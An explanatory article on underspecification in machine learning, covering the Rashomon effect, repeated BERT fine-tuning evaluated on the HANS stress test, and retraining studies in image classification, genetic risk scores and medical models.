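# Underspecification in machine learning: do models that fit the same data equally well extrapolate the same way?

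## What does it mean for a training process to be underspecified?

A machine-learning procedure is underspecified if running it again with a trivial change can produce a different model that scores just as well on the usual tests but behaves differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint November 2020) gave the problem this name. The paper covers systems ranging from image classifiers to predictors of kidney injury.

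### Training, testing and chance

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose engineers want a model that predicts from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. They collect photographs for which doctors know the answer and set the weights to small random values. Then they run an optimiser, a program that goes through the photographs repeatedly and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the model's predictions closer to the correct answers.

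A model with enough weights can do well on its training photographs by memorising them. So engineers set some photographs aside before training and score the finished model on those. This held-out data can reveal memorising but little else, because it is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same hospitals, cameras and patients as the training data. In use, the model may receive photographs from a new clinic with a different camera. These are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. A good held-out score is strong evidence that the model will do well on further photographs from the old hospitals, but much weaker evidence that it will do well at the new clinic.

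Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in a random order. A computer generates both from one number, the random seed, so changing only the seed produces a model with different weights. Many current models go through two rounds of training, each with its own random elements. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large, broad collection of data, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose.

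The training pipeline consists of the data, the architecture (the layout of the function), the optimiser and its settings, and the checks at the end.

### The definition

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of a model's risk, which is its expected error on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They write F* for the set of models a pipeline could return whose risk is at or very near the lowest achievable. The pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many distinct models, because nothing in the pipeline then determines which one it returns.

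Underspecification is therefore a property of the pipeline, not of a single model. A large F* may be harmless if its members differ only on inputs that nobody will ever supply, but it becomes a problem when they differ on inputs that matter. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital wants a model that works with any camera it might buy, but its pipeline enforces accuracy only on held-out pictures from the cameras it already owns. Whether the model also works with a new camera may then depend on the seed, the order of the data or even the training hardware.

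Choosing a model from F* this way is better described as "arbitrary" than "random". Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, reserve "random" for a decision that somebody deliberately leaves to chance, as when a city allots public housing by lottery. An arbitrary decision is one that nobody considered, perhaps because nobody knew there was a decision to make. Engineers make an arbitrary choice from F* when they train one model, see a good held-out score and deploy it.

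### Two ways to fail on new data

Many models fail in deployment for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two cases using the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors draw ink marks around moles they already suspect, so ink goes together with cancer in the training photographs. If the marks carry information that the mole's appearance doesn't, a model that uses the ink will score better on held-out photographs than one that ignores it. Every successful training run will then produce a model that uses the ink and does badly on moles no doctor has marked yet. This is a structural failure, meaning that the model with the best held-out score is the wrong one to deploy.

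Suppose instead that the marks add no information, because every marked mole in the collection also looks malignant. A model that relies on the ink and a model that relies on the mole now score the same, and both belong to F*. If the ink model then fails in use, the failure is due to underspecification, because one training run may return the good model and the next the bad one, with no difference in their held-out scores.

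The remedies differ too. To fix a structural failure, engineers have to change the data or the training goal, and they may have to give up some held-out accuracy to get a usable model. With underspecification, a good model is available without losing accuracy, but nothing selects it. Black and colleagues regard this as an opportunity, since developers can choose among equally accurate models for fairness or robustness.

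The obvious way to tell which failure a model has is to train it again. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes how the group did this. For each system, they devised a stress test, which evaluates some practically important behaviour that the ordinary held-out score leaves out. They trained several copies that usually differed only in their random starting weights, confirmed that the copies had similar held-out scores, and then ran the stress test. The copies' stress-test scores varied substantially more than their held-out scores, sometimes ten times as much, for behaviours such as a language model's sensitivity to gender and a medical model's sensitivity to the type of camera.

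Disagreement between runs is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is weaker evidence against it, because changing the seed reaches only the members of F* that the optimiser tends to find. Every learner has some inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the bias is strong, twenty runs may all produce the same kind of model even though many other kinds would have fitted just as well. This can be good or bad, depending on which kind of model the bias favours.

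### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example small enough to work by hand. It uses the standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everybody else is still susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to fit β and D to case counts from the first weeks and then forecast the peak.

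Early in an epidemic, nearly everybody is susceptible. Each infected person causes β new infections a day and has a chance of about 1/D of recovering that day, so the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate only this difference from the early counts, so any pair of β and D that gives the right difference fits them.

The height of the peak depends on something else. Peskin (2020), in *The SIR Epidemic Model*, derives it from the reproduction number R = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects directly in a fully susceptible population. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is

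peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

Take a growth rate of 0.1 a day, at which cases double about once a week, and compare an infection that lasts 7 days with one that lasts 28. (These figures are an invented illustration and do not come from D'Amour and colleagues.)

| Days infectious (D) | β | R | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.243 | 1.7 | about 10% | about 69% |
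| 28 | 0.136 | 3.8 | about 39% | about 98% |

Each version starts with ten infected people in a city of a million. After thirty days, both have about 200. At the peak, the first has about 100,000 people ill at once and the second about 386,000. The peaks differ because new infections outnumber recoveries until the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R, which is 59% in the first row and 26% in the second.

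Held-out data would not help an analyst choose between the two pairs. If the analyst set aside every fifth day of the early counts and checked the fitted curve against them, both pairs would pass. More counts from the same weeks would not help much either. As *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* points out, early data yield β only if the recovery rate is already known. β and D are therefore not separately identifiable from early counts, meaning that no amount of such data can determine a single value for each. A fitting program typically starts from a guess at β and D and adjusts both until the curve matches, so the forecast depends on the guess.

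A different kind of data, from a study that follows patients until they recover, would measure D directly, and β would follow from the growth rate. Forecasters of real epidemics face a similar problem. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* notes that the early growth rate is easy to estimate. The time from one infection to the next is harder to estimate and generally requires data on individuals, often from within households.

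The same model can also fail structurally. It assumes that people keep mixing as before. If they stay home once cases rise, the model will overestimate the peak even with the correct β and D, and a better way of choosing between pairs of values would not fix that.

### Older forms of the problem

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to one incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories. In his example, an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations will generally come within 1% of the lowest error. He printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.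 He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour noticed only after finishing the large study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

Breiman worried mainly about explanation, since an analyst shouldn't announce which variables are important if three equations fit and each makes different variables important. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied the predictions themselves, using "predictive multiplicity" to mean that nearly equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person. In a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave different predictions for over 17% of the people. For 44% of everyone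 in the dataset, the prediction depended on which near-best model was chosen.

Marx and colleagues also prove that the share of cases on which two yes-or-no models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. This is because exactly one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time therefore disagree on at most 2% of the data. But this limit holds only for the data used to measure the errors. On a new kind of input, the error rates may be anything, and the two models may disagree about nearly all of it.

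Models may reach the same answers by different routes, which Black and colleagues call procedural multiplicity. In one case they cite, two credit-scoring models made identical predictions on every point in the data, although gender explained one model's decision and income and tax payments explained the other's. Two models that work differently must give different predictions on some possible input, but nobody will observe the difference if the data contain no such input.

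Researchers now usually treat all this as one subject. The set of near-best models is called the "Rashomon set". *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose error is within a tolerance ε of a satisfactory reference model's, with ε chosen to suit the application. F* applies the same idea to the models a pipeline can return. D'Amour and colleagues added an emphasis on new kinds of input and evidence that the problem affects large practical systems.

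The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in its most general form decades earlier, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. A thing is "grue" if it is observed before some future date, say 1 January 2036, and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The generalisations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they conflict about emeralds first observed after that date. Examining more emeralds before then would not help us choose between them.

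Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would have to define "green" in two parts, with a date in the middle, just as we define "grue". He favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have projected it successfully many times before. Whether or not he was right, the preference for "green" comes from something other than the emeralds examined. For a machine-learning model, such a preference has to come from the rest of the pipeline, by design or by accident.

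Many AI systems now learn from human feedback. People judge a limited range of answers, and training turns those judgments into something like a set of values, which then guides the system in situations the judgments didn't cover. If many sets of values fit the same feedback, does training settle on one of them, and is it the one people meant?

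## What happened when one language model was fine-tuned 100 times?

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one language model 100 times on the same data. The 100 copies scored almost the same on held-out data. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

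The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and researchers soon used as the starting point for many kinds of language software. BERT comes pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and it turns text into lists of numbers. To use it for a particular task, engineers add a small classifier that converts those numbers into an answer, then fine-tune both parts on examples of the task.

### The task and its shortcuts

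The task was natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise is that the speaker lives in Carrollton, the hypothesis that they have a house there is neutral, since they may rent a flat.

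The training data came from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) and contained about 392,000 labelled pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The premises come from many kinds of written and spoken American English, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues measured held-out accuracy on another 9,815 MNLI pairs.

To find out what the copies had learned about grammar, they used HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a stress test that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick. Its 30,000 pairs are all made from templates and target three shortcuts that a model might pick up from MNLI.

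| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

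For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence patterns on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A model that follows the heuristic will therefore get nearly all of the first five right and nearly all of the others wrong. Each HANS example has a yes-or-no label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so McCoy and colleagues counted a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both as "no". Random guessing would score 50%.

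A model can use the overlap rule and still score well on MNLI because few of the dataset's examples contradict it. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports that 2,380 hypotheses in the MNLI training data consist entirely of words from their premise, and that the premise entails the hypothesis in 2,139 of those cases. That leaves 241 counterexamples among nearly 392,000 pairs. If the held-out pairs contain them in the same proportion, there are about six among the 9,815. A model could get all six wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the held-out score can hardly distinguish a model that uses the overlap rule from one that doesn't.

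### The hundred copies

The 100 runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training pairs. Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT weights, published by Google, and went through the same training pairs three times. The classifier has about 2,300 weights and BERT has about 110 million, so more than 99.99% of the weights started out identical.

On the held-out MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to give the same answers. With error rates of about 16%, two copies could have disagreed on as many as 32% of the pairs, but on average they disagreed on 6.9%. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

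Some of the 526 probably have the wrong label in the dataset. Others require knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. But a few look like the HANS examples. In one premise, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis has the same words but swaps the horses, and every copy missed the contradiction. So even the ordinary held-out data showed signs of the overlap rule, although these examples had almost no effect on the score.

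HANS produced a much wider spread, but only in some places. Where the heuristics give the right answer, all the copies did well, with no copy below 93% for any of the three. Where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer, all of them did badly, scoring between 1% and 14%. The constituent rule was similar, at 3% to 24%. The copies came apart on sentences where lexical overlap is misleading, for which the range was 5% to 55% and the average 28%. This is how the five patterns in that group turned out:

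| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
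| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy varied about as much on one pattern outside this group, ranging from 14% to 70% across the copies. Given "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", a copy should not conclude that the senators ran. The average for the constituent group does not show this range.

Most copies scored below chance on most of the variable patterns, and even the best of the hundred got a third of the subject–object swaps wrong, so these results don't show that some copies had learned English grammar and others hadn't. An engineer who chose the copy with the best HANS score would get a somewhat better model, but still a poor one. The experiment gives strong evidence that models that fit the same data equally well can behave differently, but it doesn't show that trying enough seeds would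 have produced a good model.

The better copies were responding to something in the grammar that the worse ones mostly ignored, not simply answering "no" more often. Answering "no" indiscriminately would have lowered their accuracy on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and every copy got at least 93% of those right.

All 100 copies failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so retraining with a new seed wouldn't reveal any underspecification there. The shared pretrained weights may have made this mistake the easiest solution to reach, or fine-tuning on MNLI may push any model of this kind towards it. We can't tell which from these runs, because they all started from the same pretrained BERT.

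### Why the copies differed

McCoy and colleagues explain the spread in terms of the loss surface. The loss measures how badly a model does on its training data, and it depends on the model's weights. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, training means walking downhill until the ground rises in every direction, at a point called a local minimum. The researchers suggest that the surface has many local minima that are about equally low, and that a neural network's inductive bias is too weak to favour one over another. Small details like the order of the examples then determine where a run ends up.

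This was a conjecture, since they measured the copies' answers and didn't examine the surface itself. It fits the results on the patterns that varied, but it is harder to reconcile with the results on passives, where some bias was evidently strong enough to bring all 100 runs to the same wrong answer.

They propose two remedies. One is a model with stronger inductive biases. As support, they point to children, who hear very different sentences growing up but arrive at similar grammars. The other remedy is training data that covers more kinds of sentence, so that fewer of the low points correspond to models that ignore grammar.

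Some evidence that the data matter comes from an experiment that made them worse. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on artificial pairs in which overlap and entailment always went together. Its accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap is misleading fell towards zero. Because the shortcut worked on every training pair, this is a structural failure of the kind described earlier. MNLI comes close to this, but it has 241 counterexamples. They are some evidence against the overlap rule, but apparently too little to prevent some runs from relying on it.

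Researchers had already seen networks vary widely on new inputs. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols in a string. All of them scored above 99% on ordinary held-out examples, but their scores on one set of new strings ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. That study and others like it used artificial tasks, and the researchers deliberately left certain cases out of the training data. MNLI, by contrast, is a large collection of natural language that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

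### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately. D'Amour and colleagues examined this in the language experiments of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task.

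Two of the tasks concerned gender stereotypes. In the first, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. It might, for instance, rate a sentence about a nurse as closer to the same sentence about a woman than to the one about a man. D'Amour and colleagues measured the difference between these two ratings for many occupations and compared it with the share of women in each, according to US job statistics. Across the models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The job statistics therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation between occupations in one model and about half of it in another.

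The second task was pronoun resolution, in which the model works out which person "she" or "he" refers to. Here the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

In both tasks, a model's accuracy was only weakly related to how much it relied on the stereotype, so choosing the most accurate model would have been a poor way to reduce that reliance. Models that shared a pretraining seed, and so started from the same pretrained BERT, also tended to have similar correlations. A company that fine-tunes one pretrained model many times would miss the variation between seeds.

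D'Amour and colleagues then repeated the HANS experiment with their five pretrained versions. MNLI accuracy again stayed within a narrow range, from 83.4% to 84.4%, while HANS accuracy again varied. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so a model's rank on MNLI was almost useless for predicting its rank on HANS. The pretraining seed mattered here too. The variance between the five versions' averages was about five times what one would expect if the seed had no effect.

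Five pretraining runs are a small sample, but running more is expensive. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining BERT 25 times and publishing all the results. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 on MNLI five times and checked how often pairs of models gave the same answer.

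| Test pairs | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, where the heuristics mislead | 88.3% | 81.9% |

New pretraining runs added variation, as suspected. Agreement was 3.5 percentage points lower on MNLI and 6.4 points lower on the misleading HANS pairs when the models came from different runs rather than the same one. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

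The study also tested for stereotypes in pronoun resolution, using template sentences that cover 60 occupations. Accuracy was about 63% for all the pretraining seeds, but the correlation with job statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Most of this variation came from pretraining. The averages for the 25 versions had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference.

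Two details of the set-up make me-too conclusions about other systems risky.

BERT's weights were frozen in this experiment and only the classifier on top was trained, which gives pretraining more influence than it has in ordinary fine-tuning. Five classifiers per seed is also a small sample. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more for each of five seeds, the results for four of the seeds became more similar, and only one seed still clearly differed.

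The stereotype was also fairly easy to weaken. The researchers continued pretraining each of the 25 versions on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and accuracy on the template sentences hardly changed.

More recent work finds an even larger role for pretraining. In one comparison in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well models generalised after fine-tuning. To check whether this was simply because some pretraining runs had got further than others, the researchers fine-tuned 266 runs, each from the point where it reached the same held-out loss, and the variation remained.

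They also tested whether good generalisation came from the starting weights or from the order of the data. They took ten seeds and combined each seed's starting weights with each seed's data order, which gave 100 models. A seed's original score didn't predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights. Good generalisation depended on the particular combination, so an engineer can't expect starting weights that worked well once to work well again with the data in a new order.

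### Later models on HANS

Fine-tuning BERT has not become more consistent. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 84.6% ± 0.2 on MNLI and 9.5% ± 9.8 on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading, so the spread on those pairs was as large as the average.

Larger models can do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on both datasets without fine-tuning it or showing it any examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS overall. Ten fine-tuned copies of BERT averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. They labeled about 95% of the HANS pairs "entailment", so their overall score was close to chance.

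A newer model doesn't necessarily do well on HANS, however. Gemma 3 1B, a small model that Google released in 2025, scored about 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Size seems to help, at least within a family of models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and the larger ones did better. All three did poorly without examples in the prompt and improved sharply with a few. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the data they used to pretrain two similar models, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain such scores.

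The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested Llama-2-Chat-70B on pairs with high lexical overlap. Without examples, the model was right on 67% of the pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis and 41% of those where it doesn't. Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, moved these figures to 100% and 3.6%, almost exactly what the overlap rule would produce.

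GPT-4o is now two years old and much stronger models have followed it, so 82% doesn't indicate the best score possible today. It is also the score of a single model, so it doesn't show how a second GPT-4o, pretrained from another seed, would have done on the same sentences. McCoy and colleagues could measure the spread in scores because fine-tuning BERT takes little enough compute to do 100 times.

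## Does the same thing happen in medical imaging and other applied systems?

D'Amour and Heller report that retraining changed how models behaved in every field their group tested. The evidence is strong for ordinary photographs and genetic risk scores. The early evidence for medical images was limited to ten models per task and some small test sets, but several studies from 2026 found the same pattern in models tested on patients from other hospitals.

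### The test procedure

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* applies the retraining test described earlier to the kinds of pipelines engineers use in practice. The retrained copies must have nearly equal held-out scores before the stress tests begin, because otherwise an engineer could just keep the model with the best score.

Some of the stress tests split the ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and score each group separately. Others use data from a new source, such as a camera that wasn't used for the training images. Researchers can also change one feature of an input and record how the output changes, as in the test with sentences about nurses, women and men.

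D'Amour and colleagues check three things about the spread in stress-test scores, because a spread alone isn't enough to show underspecification. They compare its size with the spread in held-out scores. They ask whether the held-out score predicts which copies do well on the stress test, because if it does, picking the copy with the best held-out score would still work. They also look for signs that the differences are systematic, because even copies that have learned the same thing will differ by a few answers by chance.

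The measured spread is a lower bound, since a few dozen copies are a small sample of the models the pipeline could return.

### Photographs

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a popular classifier from 2015, with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger model, all starting from the same weights, which Google had pretrained on 300 million images.

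They used two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary test photographs, pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded by a program. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
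|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Too bright | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of ResNet-50 copies trained from different random seeds had a spread 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the copies scored below 17.3% or above 22.1% on the pixelated images. The test has 50,000 images, so chance in the choice of images can't explain so wide a spread. On overexposed images, though, the copies' scores stayed close together, so how much the seed matters depends on the kind of new input.

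The researchers found no reliable correlation between a copy's ordinary score and how well it handled degraded images. Doing well on one kind of damage also didn't predict doing well on another. An engineer who tested only for blur could therefore pick a copy that is unusually bad with low contrast.

The effect was milder on ObjectNet. Scores varied about twice as much as on ordinary images for ResNet-50 and five times as much for BiT, and BiT copies that scored better on ordinary images tended somewhat to score better on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47). To check whether the differences were systematic, the researchers calculated how much the copies' scores would vary if errors fell on them at random. Chance could explain the variation among ResNet-50 copies on ordinary images (p = 0.203) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

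All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, though how badly varied with the seed. Most of the failure was common to every copy, as it was for BERT on passive sentences. Retraining with different seeds can't show whether a different pipeline would have avoided the shared failure.

### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues use one to predict the pressure inside a person's eye, with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their example shows underspecification in a linear model rather than a neural network.

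People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the variants in a stretch nearly always occur together, and it is hard to tell which of them affects the trait. Geneticists commonly group such variants into clusters and use one variant to represent each cluster. Any variant in a cluster works almost equally well in the population used to build the score.

The researchers made 1,000 versions of the score, each with a different choice of representatives from the 129 clusters, and fitted them to 82,309 people from the British group. All versions performed about equally well on another 9,662 people from that group, but their performance varied far more on 14,898 people from the non-British group. The rank correlation between the versions' performance in the two groups was 0.135, so a version's rank among British people accounted for less than 2% of the variation in its rank among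 the others.

One of the 1,000 versions used the representatives that a standard genetics program would choose. It did slightly better than most on the British test data and no better than the rest on the non-British data.

The likely reason is that populations differ in which variants people inherit together. If a chosen variant has no effect of its own, it predicts the trait only where people tend to inherit it with the variant that does. We can't tell from the British data which of the chosen variants have no effect of their own, because all of them predict the trait in that population. Of the studies in the paper, this one is most like the epidemic example, since we can see exactly what the data leave undetermined and why adding more British patients would hardly help.

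### Hospital records

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common among hospital patients. A model that predicts it from health records can use physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as which tests a doctor ordered and when. Operational signals are informative because a doctor who orders an unusual test at night is probably worried, but they depend on each hospital's daily routine.

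D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on records from a set of 703,782 patients. The models differed in their random seed and in the type of recurrent unit, the part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next. The researchers then made two edited versions of the test records, one with the time of day shifted and one with the time shifted and some laboratory tests removed. If a model relied purely on physiology, shifting the time alone should hardly change its predictions.

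The spread in the models' overall scores widened only modestly after these edits, so by the paper's first check this is one of its weaker cases. But the edits also changed many individual decisions about whether to raise an alarm, and the changed decisions mostly involved different patients and times from one model to another. Two models could lose about the same amount of overall accuracy and still make mistakes on different patients, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the overall score.

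### Retinas and skin

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. Screening programmes use many kinds of camera, so a model has to work with all of them. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same retinal model ten times with different random seeds and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

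They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and AUC is less precise on a smaller set, so the researchers used a statistical test that allowed for this (z = 2.47). If the true spreads were the same, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

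That is fairly good evidence that these ten copies varied more on this camera, but much weaker evidence about cameras in general, since only one was new. Ten copies also give only a rough estimate of the spread, because the standard deviation has a margin of error of about 25%.

The group's evidence of a systematic difference comes from calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. Two of the ten copies had matching calibration on the known cameras but not on the new one. If a clinic with the new camera referred every patient whose predicted risk was above a fixed threshold to a specialist, the number of referrals would depend on which copy it had installed. This example shows that such pairs can occur, but not how common they are.

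The researchers trained ten copies of a model that recognises common skin conditions from photographs and compared their accuracy across the types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its colour and how it reacts to sun. Overall accuracy was stable across the copies, but accuracy within some skin types varied more. This extra variation was nominally significant for type IV skin, which is light to moderate brown and seldom burns (p = 0.03), but not for type II, which is fair and burns easily (p = 0.29).

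The samples are small, with 798 cases of type IV skin and 437 of type II, and the paper calls the result exploratory. The value of 0.03 also isn't corrected for the number of skin types compared. Correcting for just these two would double it to 0.06. D'Amour and Heller also point out that trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, and that some of the estimates may be wrong. This evidence alone doesn't establish that the seed determines how fairly a skin model treats different patients.

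The evidence for this kind of effect is better in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs that differ only in their seed and finds that they disagree on how unequally the model serves different ethnic groups. Results for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the error margin from a single run would suggest, because that margin allows only for the choice of test recordings. A developer who trained one model and published its error rate for each group with such a margin would mislead readers about how certain those figures are.

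The retinal and skin models were research versions, and the group checked them only on randomly held-out data. Medical researchers have long expected more testing. D'Amour and Heller mention the reporting guidelines STARD and TRIPOD, which include external validation, a test on patients from somewhere else. Such a test can catch a bad model before a hospital uses it, but it has to be done on the exact trained model the hospital will install, since a good result for one training run doesn't carry over to the next.

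### When one medical model beats another

Most papers in medical imaging propose a new model and show that it scores higher than an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how often such a claim would be false after accounting for the variation in scores caused by the random seed.

They started from an earlier analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues, which calls a claim doubtful if there is more than a 5% probability that the supposedly better model is really the worse one. That analysis took account of the size of the test set but not of the seed, and it already found 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers doubtful. (In segmentation, the model outlines something in the image, such as a tumour.)

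For segmentation, Sanchez and colleagues add the seed's contribution to the uncertainty of the difference between models A and B:

total variance = variance from the test set + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here δ is the standard deviation of a model's score between training runs. They took 0.01, or one percentage point, as a typical value for both models, based on published studies. A larger test set shrinks the first term but leaves the other two unchanged. Even with unlimited test patients, the difference between the models' scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 1.4 points. Model A would then have to lead by about 1.65 times that, or 2.3 points, to bring the probability of a false claim below 5%. With test sets of realistic size, the required lead in their simulations was above 3 points, which is larger than the improvements many papers report.

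A skin-lesion study from July 2026 had this problem with a far smaller spread. *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* proposes a model that outlines lesions and compares it with two established models, using three seeds for each. It scores them with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much a model's outline overlaps an expert's, from 0 to 1. Changing the seed moved the score by only 0.0005 to 0.0011, but the new model's average lead over one of the established models was 0.0010. With one of the three seeds, the new model scored lowest.

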